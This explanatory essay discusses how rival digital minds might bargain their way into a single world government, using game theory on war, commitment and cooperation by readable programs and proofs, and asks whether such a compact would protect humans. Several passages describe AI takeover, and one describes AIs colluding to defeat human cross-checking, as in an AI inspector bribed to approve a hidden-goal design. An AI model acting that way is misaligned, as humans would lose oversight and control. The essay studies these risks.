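# A global government formed by agreement among digital minds, and whether it would protect humans

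## What a singleton by agreement is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005; published in a journal in 2006). A singleton could form if one state or machine got so far ahead that nobody could stop it. It could also form by agreement. Several powers, none of them able to rule alone, might set up a common agency above themselves and give it the means to hold them all to the terms.

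The powers that might form a singleton by agreement include digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware, either AI systems or emulations of human brains. A compact is a voluntary agreement by which digital minds set up a singleton. Its parties are the minds or groups whose consent it needs and whose interests its terms serve. Humans might be parties, or they might only live under the singleton. No such compact exists, so the case for and against one starts from definitions, theoretical argument and forecasts about technology.

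### Two powers and many shapes

Bostrom says the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The United Nations falls far short of this standard, since it cannot disarm a great power and levies no taxes. Even a true world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe, as long as they were too far apart to affect one another.

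The definition of a singleton doesn't require a single mind or a central bureaucracy. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an uploaded human who has become superintelligent and taken over. A singleton could contain a wide variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its policy. A superintelligent machine in charge might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as general security. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton must have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, inefficiency, and a tendency to expand their own powers. Some would have these faults, but others might not. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum uses a looser test, under which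 humanity would be a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent, with or without a world government.

The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses "singleton" more narrowly, to mean one ultimate AI that controls everything, and contrasts this with a world of many AIs in some sort of equilibrium. By that definition, a compact among many AIs would count as "polytheism", even if its common agency could crush any member that broke the terms. Bostrom's broader definition is better for judging a compact because it classifies a world by where final power lies rather than by how many minds live in it.

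### Four routes

The most direct route to a singleton is conquest. An agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom notes that trying to create a singleton by force has its own drawbacks and risks in a multipolar world, meaning one with several independent powers and no agency above them.

A singleton could form by convergence, without force or negotiation. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together make up an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense. The shared values would have to be compatible, because two minds that each want everything for themselves have the same value in one sense but will fight each other.

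A singleton could also arise from the spread of a self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom's version includes a rule that followers should favor other followers. At first this is worth little, because a follower meets few others. The benefit grows with the number of followers, and past some point it is in everyone else's interest to adopt the code, whatever they think of its morals. Bostrom adds the condition that monitoring and enforcement must be feasible enough.

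A small model (not Bostrom's) makes the condition easier to see. Suppose a share $p$ of all agents follow the code, an agent loses $c$ by following it, and preferential treatment from everybody would be worth $b$. Treatment from a share $p$ is then worth $pb$, and an outsider gains by joining once $pb > c$. But the outsider could also pretend to join. If monitors catch a pretender with probability $d$, and those caught get nothing, then pretending yields $(1-d)pb$ on average. Honest membership yields $pb - c$, which is more only if $dpb > c$. Suppose $b$ is four times $c$. With perfect monitoring, honesty is better once more than a quarter of all agents follow the code. If monitors catch half the pretenders, more than half of all agents must follow it. If they catch one in four, honesty is never better than pretence, however many have joined. Below the threshold, some agents have to follow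 the code at a loss, or out of conviction, for it to get started.

To make a singleton, a universally adopted code must also be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. A rule against lying would leave the world as multipolar as before, but a code that settled who may build which weapons, how to divide new territory and what everyone must do to a violator would in effect be a government. Such a code would not help anyone who could not follow it or prove that they were following it, and it is not obvious that humans could do either.

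The remaining route is a treaty, such as a compact among digital minds. Bostrom doesn't list treaties by name in his note, but he does say that support for a singleton could build gradually as coordination problems become more pressing, and that a catastrophe might speed this up, as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman describes a digital version in which two mutually distrustful states, each with a government staffed by copies from its own line of emulations, want to restrict dangerous technology. A treaty between them would fail without inspection, so joint teams of copies from both lines inspect everyone. Shulman argues that extending this arrangement to many such groups could produce a global singleton. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one motive for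 rivals to sign, which is that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a contender than a 20% chance of all of it.

In practice the routes could combine. A compact might begin as a treaty among the three or four strongest minds and then grow as the moral code does, by favouring those who sign. The last to sign would have had little real choice, so agreement can be more or less voluntary.

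### What digital minds can do that states cannot

Human states have signed treaties for centuries without forming a singleton. Digital minds might form one because of a few properties that come with running on computers.

Copying is the best established of these. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, point out that a copy of an AI can include its memory state as well as its code, so the copy starts with the same "lifetime experience". An operator can also halt an instance, resume it later or restore it from a backup. Today's language models already run as many instances at once. A party to a compact might therefore be millions of copies of one AI. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that if the original's goals are non-indexical, meaning they don't refer to "me", copying it produces many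 agents with the same motivations and also provides a great deal of data for predicting what they will do. An extreme case is Shulman's superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The number of parties to such an agreement is an open question. Genewein and colleagues describe one possible AI society as one or more "super-collectives" of fairly similar members who share knowledge continuously and cooperate closely, and another as a fluid market of very diverse specialists and generalists. A few collectives could perhaps negotiate a treaty clause by clause, but millions of unlike minds could hardly do so. If they established order at all, they would more likely do it through something like the moral code.

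The speed of digital minds could also make it harder for a compact to protect humans. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. The comparison is rough, since a single thought may take many clock cycles. At a thousandfold speed-up, an eighty-year human life would span eighty thousand years of the minds' own time. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening at historically typical intervals, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan. They conclude that human security would require an ultra-stable peace, which is a far stronger demand than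 we usually make of human treaties.

Digital minds can also reproduce as fast as they can get hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect their population to change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. An operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed one, whereas producing a human baby takes nine months. An agreement that gave every mind an equal vote would therefore give control to whichever party copied itself fastest. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a given cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds.

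Inspection and the editing of motives are more speculative. Shulman imagines testing an emulation's loyalties by putting copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing the software directly. No human government can do this to a foreign minister. But software minds are not necessarily easy to read, and Bostrom and Shulman allow that opaque AIs could be better liars than humans. A digital mind might also edit its own goals so that it will keep a promise, but an attacker might edit them so that it breaks the promise. And a mind that adopted new motives by mistake might no longer want the old ones back.

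If both techniques worked well, the parties to an agreement could have an AI that they all trusted to carry it out and enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman call such an AI a treaty bot, and human diplomacy has had nothing like it.

### What a singleton would be good for, and what it would risk

In Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. He gives four examples of problems that may be unsolvable in a world with many independent agencies at the top.

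- Arms races are costly even when no war follows, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction.
- A race to colonize space could burn up the resources that everyone wanted to reach. Bostrom relies here on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton.
- One state, group or individual could gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm the rest of humanity or to take most of what there is. The winner might well form a singleton of its own, but Bostrom thinks that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equitably.
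- Evolutionary pressure could push a population somewhere terrible. A singleton could change which traits lead to success.

The evolutionary problem is especially severe for digital minds. Shulman argues that under intense competition, a group that falls behind may no longer be able to pay for its own hardware. Competition could force widespread adoption of software changes that raise productivity but also raise the risk of insanity or changed values. The result could be a population in which neither earlier humans nor earlier emulations would see anything of value. So the minds themselves would have a reason to want a singleton, and Shulman finds it plausible that emulations would try to create one if they could solve the coordination problems.

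The great disadvantage of a singleton is that it might be a bad one. When a state goes bad, other states overtake it or intervene, some of its people leave, foreign science reaches it, and reformers can point to happier societies nearby. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because there are no other societies outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce this hazard, but that depends on the singleton being good and staying good. He also mentions the burden of extra bureaucracy, which could be larger or smaller than the gains from coordination. He thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge, which would be a case of lock-in (values or institutions that will very probably persist for a very long time).

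Creating a singleton by agreement instead of conquest avoids the damage of a war for supremacy, but it does not restore outside checks. Digital minds could end their arms race and share out the solar system peacefully, and humans could still end up with nothing if the agreement doesn't serve their interests. Shulman writes that emulations make a singleton easier to form, which raises the danger of one with objectionable values but lowers the danger from unrestrained competition. He advises shaping the character of the early emulations, through careful selection and testing, before they have the power to form a singleton.

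The singleton hypothesis, as Bostrom calls it, is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He treats it as an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". He cites the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, as well as technologies that could support a singleton, such as better surveillance and reliable lie detection. He also notes that cryptography could work against one by making strongly centralized control harder. The historical trend is only suggestive, because every past merger left other groups outside and a singleton would have to include them all.

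Even a reader who accepts Bostrom's opinion has learned little about a compact, because the hypothesis covers conquest and convergence as well. A compact that protects humans for good is a much narrower outcome, and several separate things have to go right for it. Suppose there are five of them, each with a four-in-five chance given that the earlier ones went well. The chance of all five is then only about one in three. The figures are invented, but they show why somebody judging a real or predicted compact should take the questions one at a time, in this order:

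1. Would it form at all? Rival minds have to prefer a share to a fight, and they have to agree on the shares.
2. Can the parties check one another's promises, including promises about what they will want later?
3. Would it last, on the minds' own clock as well as the human one?
4. Do the founding terms (the rules, shares and guarantees that the parties fix at the start) include a protective clause, one that guarantees humans safety, resources or a say?
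5. Can anyone later remove that protection, whether by amending the clause or by leaving its words in place and draining them of effect?

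## Why rival minds would agree, and on what terms

Rivals have a reason to agree because war destroys things that the winner would have liked to keep. If two rivals can foresee roughly how a war would go, they should be able to find a division that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war if such divisions exist. He wrote about human states but assumed only that each side wants more rather than less and can weigh risks, so his argument applies to digital minds at least as well.

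Suppose two minds, A and B, dispute everything within reach, which has a total value of 1. A war would destroy 20% of it, and the winner would take the rest. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) also treats the damage as a fraction of the prize. If A would win with probability 0.6, fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. B should accept anything above 0.32, which leaves up to 0.68 for A. Any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is therefore better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

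Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. The last assumption may seem doubtful for digital minds, since perhaps only one of them can control the ultimate weapon. Fearon argues that rivals can still compensate each other with something else, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. A lottery with the same odds as the war would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for both than fighting. Powell argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is trust, because such agreements exist but nothing stops a disappointed party from fighting anyway.

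### How much there is to gain

For minds that care only about the average size of their share, the width of the bargaining range equals the fraction that war would destroy. If war destroyed 2% instead of 20%, A would accept no less than 0.588 and B would concede no more than 0.608. This is a weakness in the case for a compact, because digital wars might destroy little. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over the production.

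Risk aversion can keep the bargaining range open even if war would destroy nothing. Many goals have diminishing returns, so the first galaxy matters far more than the thousandth. If B's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, a 40% chance of winning everything is worth no more to B than a guaranteed 16% share, which leaves plenty to bargain over. A mind that values each extra galaxy as much as the last doesn't have this reason to settle.

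Fearon's result shows that some peaceful division is better than war, but that division need not involve a common agency. A and B could draw a border and keep their armies. A compact would spare them the cost of keeping those armies. Powell notes that many models of war leave out the cost of deterrence, and that a state may prefer to fight if arming forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If A and B each had to spend a tenth of the total on defence forever, their armed peace would waste as much as the war in the example. A common agency that could safely disarm both would save most of that. It could also hold them to promises that a border treaty cannot secure, which matters a great deal once their relative strength starts to change.

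### Which split they would choose

The bargaining range contains many possible deals, and A and B want opposite ends of it. John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. He required that the deal waste nothing, that it treat identically placed parties alike, that it not depend on the units in which each measures its own utility, and that removing options nobody chose not change the result. Only one rule meets these conditions: maximize the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If A's share is $x$, that means maximizing

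$$(x - 0.48)(0.68 - x)$$

which gives $x = 0.58$. A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42. Each receives its war value plus half of the 0.20 that they save by not fighting.

This assumes linear utilities, meaning that twice the share is worth twice as much. If B's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of its share while A's stays linear, Nash's solution gives B a share of only about 0.31. So the mind that is more afraid of ending up with nothing gets worse terms. Easily satisfied parties may therefore do badly in such negotiations, since they will agree easily but may accept very little.

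Nash's conditions are reasonable, but a mind need not adopt them, so even very clever minds could disagree about which split is rational. B could propose an equal split of 0.50 each, while A could propose dividing by the odds of victory, which would give A 0.60. Both proposals lie inside the range. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, another standard theory, the split depends on the parties' patience. In versions where either side can walk away and fight, that threat changes the split only if fighting is worth more to that side than the split itself. Two equally patient minds would then settle at about 0.50, because A's war value is only 0.48.

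### One agency with merged aims

A treaty can list who owns what, but a common agency will also face decisions that nobody foresaw at the signing, so it needs some aim of its own. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 suggests what this aim should look like. Suppose each party ranks gambles by their expected utility, and the agency does too. Suppose also that the agency is indifferent whenever all the parties are, and that it prefers one option to another whenever some party does and none prefers the opposite. Then the agency must act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' utilities:

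$$W = w_A u_A + w_B u_B$$

The bargaining weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ are positive and determine how much each party's preferences count in the common agency's decisions.

Merging aims in this way can produce gains beyond the resources saved by avoiding war. For example, one star system might yield three units of what A wants or one unit of what B wants, while another might yield one unit for A or three for B. If A and B split each system in half, each gets two units. An agency that weighted both aims equally would devote each system to the aim it serves best, and each party would get three.

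Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, since any positive pair satisfies his conditions. Even "equal weights" has no meaning until the parties agree on a scale. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten leaves A's preferences unchanged but gives A ten times the influence on $W$, unless $w_A$ is cut to a tenth. A party would gain by convincing the others that it cared more intensely.

A party's weight can also differ from its share. With logarithmic utilities, weights of 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B do give them shares of 0.58 and 0.42. But if both utilities are linear and the agency maximizes $0.58x + 0.42(1-x)$, it will give everything to A, because each unit it moves from B to A raises the total. With equal weights it would be indifferent between all splits. Minds with linear utilities would therefore have to write their shares into the founding terms and let the agency pool aims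 only within those limits. The theorem also assumes that the parties agree about probabilities. If their forecasts differ, they may prefer weights that change over time.

So Harsanyi describes what a completed merger would look like, and the parties still have to bargain over the numbers that go into it.

### Two arguments that they would unite

In "Unification by treaty", part of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how such a merger might happen. He starts from a multipolar world after the arrival of machine intelligence. A treaty would end arms races and the rush into space, as any singleton could, and would also let the parties develop more advanced AI slowly enough to vet each new design. But Bostrom adds that large gains don't guarantee agreement. Humans would benefit greatly from less overfishing and lower military spending, yet they mostly fail to arrange either.

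Bostrom attributes the failure to the difficulty of ensuring compliance and of strategic bargaining. New technology might make compliance easier to ensure, although violators would also have new ways to hide. He is less hopeful about strategic bargaining, but he sees no clear reason why it would delay an agreement for long if the parties were ever going to reach one. A multipolar world might therefore become a singleton almost immediately. If the parties never agreed, one coalition might win a war and form a singleton, or the conflict might go on indefinitely.

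Faster thinking speeds up an agreement only if the parties were ever going to reach one. Minds that think a thousand times faster can exchange offers a thousand times faster, so ordinary haggling shouldn't take long. But extra thinking time doesn't help if one of them has irrevocably committed itself to an impossible demand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. He is arguing against the idea that humans could stay safe by using AIs to check one another. Suppose one AI, which secretly wants to make staples, designs nanotechnology, and another, which secretly wants to make paperclips, inspects the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the design. If the inspector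 can verify this commitment, it has every reason to approve, and the designer doesn't need to know what the inspector wants.

The example is persuasive that such agents could gain by cooperating. If they can verify each other's commitments, remaining rivals wastes something both could use, and Harsanyi's theorem describes the single agent they could become. But Yudkowsky stipulates an even split. The designer could instead commit to offering a tenth while the inspector commits to rejecting anything under nine tenths, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which of them should give way. Each AI also gets almost nothing without the other, so the range of deals both would accept is about as wide as it can be. Two superpowers with good chances of winning a war would gain much less from a deal. Yudkowsky's argument makes a compact look possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting the terms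 or how likely the parties are to agree on any.

### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A still expects to win with probability 0.6, but B has found a flaw in A's defences and puts its chance at 0.7. If war would destroy 20% of what they are dividing, A won't accept a share below 0.48 and B won't accept one below 0.56. These add up to 1.04, so no division satisfies both. In general, if war destroys a fraction $d$ of the total, the bargaining range disappears when the two estimates of victory sum to more than $1/(1-d)$, which is 1.25 in this example.

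B could tell A about the flaw, but then A would fix it. Fearon describes the same difficulty before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but they couldn't bring the two estimates together by saying so, because the Russians had no reason to believe them and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

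War can also follow from a sensible gamble. Suppose A makes a final offer without knowing how strong B is. A weak B would win a war with probability 0.4 and accept a share of 0.32, but a strong B would win with probability 0.55 and reject anything below 0.44. If A offers 0.44, it keeps 0.56 for certain. If it offers 0.32, it keeps 0.68 when B is weak but has to fight when B is strong, and fighting is worth only 0.36 to A. The low offer is better on average as long as A thinks the chance of a strong B is below 37.5%, so A would knowingly accept a risk of war up to that level. Asking B how strong it is doesn't help, since a weak B would also claim to be strong. Fearon recounts that German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster in July 1914.

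Superintelligence could remove part of this problem by eliminating honest mistakes about relative strength. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that accurate and trusted AI judgement could stop rivals from overestimating their own strength, and that neutral AI arbiters could settle disputes about facts. Harsanyi argued that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. But A and B have different information, and each has a reason to keep some of it secret, so their estimates could still differ.

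### Commitments, threats and hold-outs

Bostrom warns in his chapter on treaties that some machine minds might be able to make unbreakable commitments and let others verify them. This ability would help minds keep agreements but could make agreements harder to reach. A mind whose participation is essential could commit, before anyone else does, to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gains. In the running example, A would demand 0.678 and leave B with 0.322, slightly more than B would get from war. B's best response is to accept. But if B has made the same commitment at the same moment, B is demanding 0.518, so the demands add up to 1.196 and the two minds fight. Each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least about what the other is doing.

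A mind might protect itself by committing to refuse unfair offers, but this works only if the parties have similar ideas of fairness. If A insists on 0.60 because those are its odds of winning, and B won't concede more than the 0.58 that Nash's solution gives A, both think they are resisting exploitation and they go to war over 0.02. Yudkowsky has proposed a softer rule: accept unfair offers sometimes, but not often enough for the other side to gain by making them. B thinks a gain of 0.10 over war is fair for A, and A's demand would give it 0.12. B could accept with a probability just under 0.10/0.12, or five in six. A then does slightly worse on average than if it had asked for 0.58, so it has no reason to exaggerate its demands. If the disagreement is sincere, the two will probably still make a deal, with about a one-in-six risk of war.

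A party can also use threats to improve its terms, by making war worse. Suppose A builds a weapon that would lower the value of war to 0.40 for itself and to 0.10 for B. Even if A is no more likely to win, B would now concede up to 0.90, and Nash's solution would raise A's share from 0.58 to 0.65. B has the same incentive to build a similar weapon, so both may end up with roughly the terms they started with, while a breakdown would be much more destructive. Bostrom and Shulman describe such brinkmanship as a deep game-theoretic problem that can lead to major losses, but they allow that AI could discourage it by making credible commitments against it possible.

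Agreement becomes harder with more parties. If ten minds each hold a veto over a compact that would save 0.20 in total, an even division gives each a gain of 0.02. If each holds out for 0.03, the compact fails. A mind may also prefer to stay outside and enjoy the peace without contributing to it. The obvious remedy is to start the compact without everyone and make staying out unpleasant, but this looks rather like conquest to those outside. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that interests threatened by an emerging single AI power will oppose it, and that a first strike is only one form this opposition could take. Bostrom and Shulman add that stronger coordination at one level can weaken it at another. A bloc of copies that cooperate perfectly with one another may be much better at resisting a global agreement.

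### When one side is gaining strength

The strongest reason for pessimism is an expected shift in power, which can prevent agreement even without secrets or hard bargaining. Suppose both minds know that A's chance of winning a war will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. War will then be worth 0.72 to A, so B can expect at most 0.28 from any later bargain, and as little as 0.08 if A drives the hardest possible one. Fighting today is worth 0.32 to B, so B does better to attack now unless A can bind itself not to use its future strength.

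A could try to compensate B in advance. Powell's model allows for this by dividing a flow of resources period by period. The most A can offer B is the whole flow until the shift happens and 0.28 per period afterwards. B still prefers war if it is patient enough to value the next period's resources at more than about 94% of this period's. For a very patient B, Powell's condition for war is that the increase in A's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of resources that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that war destroys. Here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.20. The increase could have been as large as 0.25, taking A's chance of winning to 0.85, without provoking a very patient B. Gradual growth is less dangerous than a sudden jump because the parties can adjust the shares as they go.

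The balance of power among digital minds could well shift suddenly. *Superintelligence* describes a possible "second transition", in which a further breakthrough gives one of several surviving powers a decisive advantage. For example, emulations doing research might build an AI that can improve itself. If research runs thousands of times faster than it does today, a lead of a few days might be enough, unless the discovery leaks to rivals just as quickly. Bostrom and Shulman see a similar danger in space, where a society with access to unclaimed resources could soon dwarf one without it. They think rivals may be more likely to race to grow until one is dominant enough to coerce the others easily than to attack immediately and suffer heavy losses.

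An advantage to striking first has the same effect, since a party that keeps talking gives up its chance to strike first. Suppose that attacking first adds 12.5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning and takes as much from the defender. A will now refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.725 × 0.8 = 0.58, and B only if it gets at least 0.525 × 0.8 = 0.42. These shares add up to 1, so the bargaining range has shrunk to a single point. With any larger advantage, no agreement is safe without outside enforcement. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this extreme have caused many human wars by themselves, because rivals with the same weapons have stayed at peace for years. Software attacks that work only once, but against many targets at the same time, could create advantages large enough to do so.

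Historical evidence suggests that commitment problems are serious but not hopeless. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually understood each other's strength. Distrust of any settlement explains such long wars better than hidden information does. But Fearon observes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that these wars often end in negotiated settlements, which should be impossible if the parties could never trust one another.

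A compact could solve the problem of shifting power, since a common agency could stop A from exploiting its growth. But A has to agree before it grows. It has most reason to agree when nobody knows who will pull ahead, because the compact then insures each party against falling behind. Once A is confident of reaching 0.9, it will want either much better terms or no compact.

### The case that the world stays multipolar

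Bostrom and Shulman conclude that AI seems especially useful for enforcing agreements, but it is less clear how much it can help parties reach them. A treaty bot that all parties trusted would widen the set of possible deals, because it could handle terms that require judgement and that no legal contract could specify. The parties would still have to choose one of those deals.

If rival digital minds fail to agree on a government, they might coexist indefinitely. In a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a single superintelligence or several would end up shaping the future. In their simplest model, a leader can attack and a follower, which arrives later, can defend. The attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the follower's lag plus the time needed to prepare a defence. If the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the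 defence time 3, the leader almost certainly wins. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%.

The paper provisionally predicts that attack will be faster than defence and take less time than the lag, which favours a single winner by force. It reaches a different result with more AIs, each unsure whether it is in the lead. An attacker then has to defeat every rival, and it could lose everything to an attack that another AI has already prepared. Both changes favour defence and so a multipolar world.

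None of these models contains a compact, because they are built on the assumption that the AIs won't bargain. The justification for this comes from Fearon's own conditions. The AIs have secrets and reasons to lie about them, and a follower that makes concessions to the leader still has to fear attack afterwards. The second reason is weaker for digital minds, because treaty bots and inspectable software might let the leader bind itself. Whether a deal is possible also affects whether secrecy is desirable. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less likely in the polarity models, but in Fearon's model it causes wars that a bargain could have prevented.

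Even successful bargaining might not lead to a singleton. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that if trade gave the leader a reason to honour an agreement, the likely result would be a multipolar world. That seems right where defence takes few resources and power changes slowly, because A and B could then keep their own forces and lose little. A compact becomes more attractive as armed peace takes more resources and large shifts in power come closer, but those conditions also give the parties the most reason to strike first. On this evidence, a compact is a serious possibility, but the claim that intelligence alone would produce one is not well supported.

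### Signs that bargaining is failing

Outsiders can't observe a bargaining range directly. They may still be able to see some of the following:

- The rivals' estimates of their own chances add up to far more than 1, and showing each other evidence doesn't bring them closer. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a sum above 1.25 leaves nothing to agree on.
- Parties announce minimum demands and make them irrevocable before serious talks begin, especially if the demands add up to more than there is to share.
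- A party builds weapons that would make war worse for its rival without improving its own chance of winning. It is probably preparing threats.
- The fastest-growing party refuses any limit that would still bind it after it has grown, and slower ones start setting deadlines.
- Negotiators spend their time on alliances within the group, or on ever larger payments to the last few who haven't signed.
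- A party becomes more willing to fight as it learns more about its rival.

The last of these helps distinguish one kind of failure from another. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain of what he wanted and more certain that they couldn't accommodate him. If mutual ignorance were preventing a settlement, better information should make one easier to reach. When better information makes a settlement harder, disclosing more about military strength won't help, and the parties need some way to bind their future conduct.

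Shows of force are harder to interpret. A costly mobilization can mean that talks have collapsed, but Fearon explains that it can also be the only believable way for a strong party to reveal its strength, and a deal may follow. Delay is more informative, provided the observer accounts for how fast the minds think. For minds that think a thousand times faster than people, a one-week deadlock is equivalent to a human deadlock of about nineteen years.

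## Checking that the other parties will keep their promises

Suppose A and B have agreed on a split and now have to disarm. Each can do so, or it can secretly keep its weapons. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give payoffs that fit this situation. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B disarms | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
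| A cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is "one-shot" if the parties play it only once. If B disarms, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by disarming. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by disarming. Either way, A gains one unit by cheating, and the same is true for B. So both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by disarming. Promising to disarm doesn't help, because a party that meant to cheat would make the same promise.

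People often keep promises that they would gain by breaking. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains this by our evolution in small groups, where a good reputation was valuable and an instinctive dislike of cheating was an easy way to get one. A digital mind might not have that instinct. Reputation is also a weak motive when a compact is being founded, because a party that cheats successfully while everyone else disarms may never need anyone's trust again. Even two altruists can face the same dilemma if they have different plans for the world, because the payoffs already include everything that A and B care about.

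### Programs that read each other

Digital minds might be able to show each other how they make decisions. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, modelled this by having each player submit a computer program that plays on its behalf and can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates (here, disarms) if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects (cheats). If A and B both submit it, each gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

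Tennenholtz proved that a similar trick works in any game with a finite number of players and strategies. Programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, which is the payoff that the others can hold it down to. In the disarmament game each player's threat point is 1, so there is an equilibrium in which B always disarms and A cheats 40% of the time. A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2, but B would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Visible code can therefore enforce a deal, but A and B still have to bargain over which deal to make.

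Cooperation that depends on matching code is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the two programs defect against each other. Rival minds with different origins would be very unlikely to have identical code.

A could instead run B's program to see what it does. But if B's program starts by running A's, neither ever finishes. To avoid this, each program can cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the other and copy its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after about twenty steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe simulation-based programs as relatively robust because they respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically.

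### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which reasons about its opponent instead of running it. FairBot looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about computer programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

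It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it looks as though they might wait for each other forever, or give up and defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

*If a formal system can prove that "a proof of S would make S true", then it can prove S.*

A consistent system of this kind cannot prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the system can prove it, although this may seem trivial because a proof is supposed to guarantee truth. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

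Take two FairBots, which may have different source code. Let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The symbol $\Box$ means "there is a proof that".

1. The first program cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, so $\Box B \rightarrow A$. In the same way, $\Box A \rightarrow B$.
2. A proof that both cooperate would supply a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$.
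3. By step 1, both programs would then cooperate. So $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$. The formal system can prove this just from the definitions of the two programs.
4. Step 3 is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "both cooperate" as S. The system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
5. Each program finds such a proof and cooperates.

Step 3 shows that a proof of cooperation would be self-fulfilling, without assuming that anybody will cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that both parties do cooperate. The same argument doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, not on proofs of defection.

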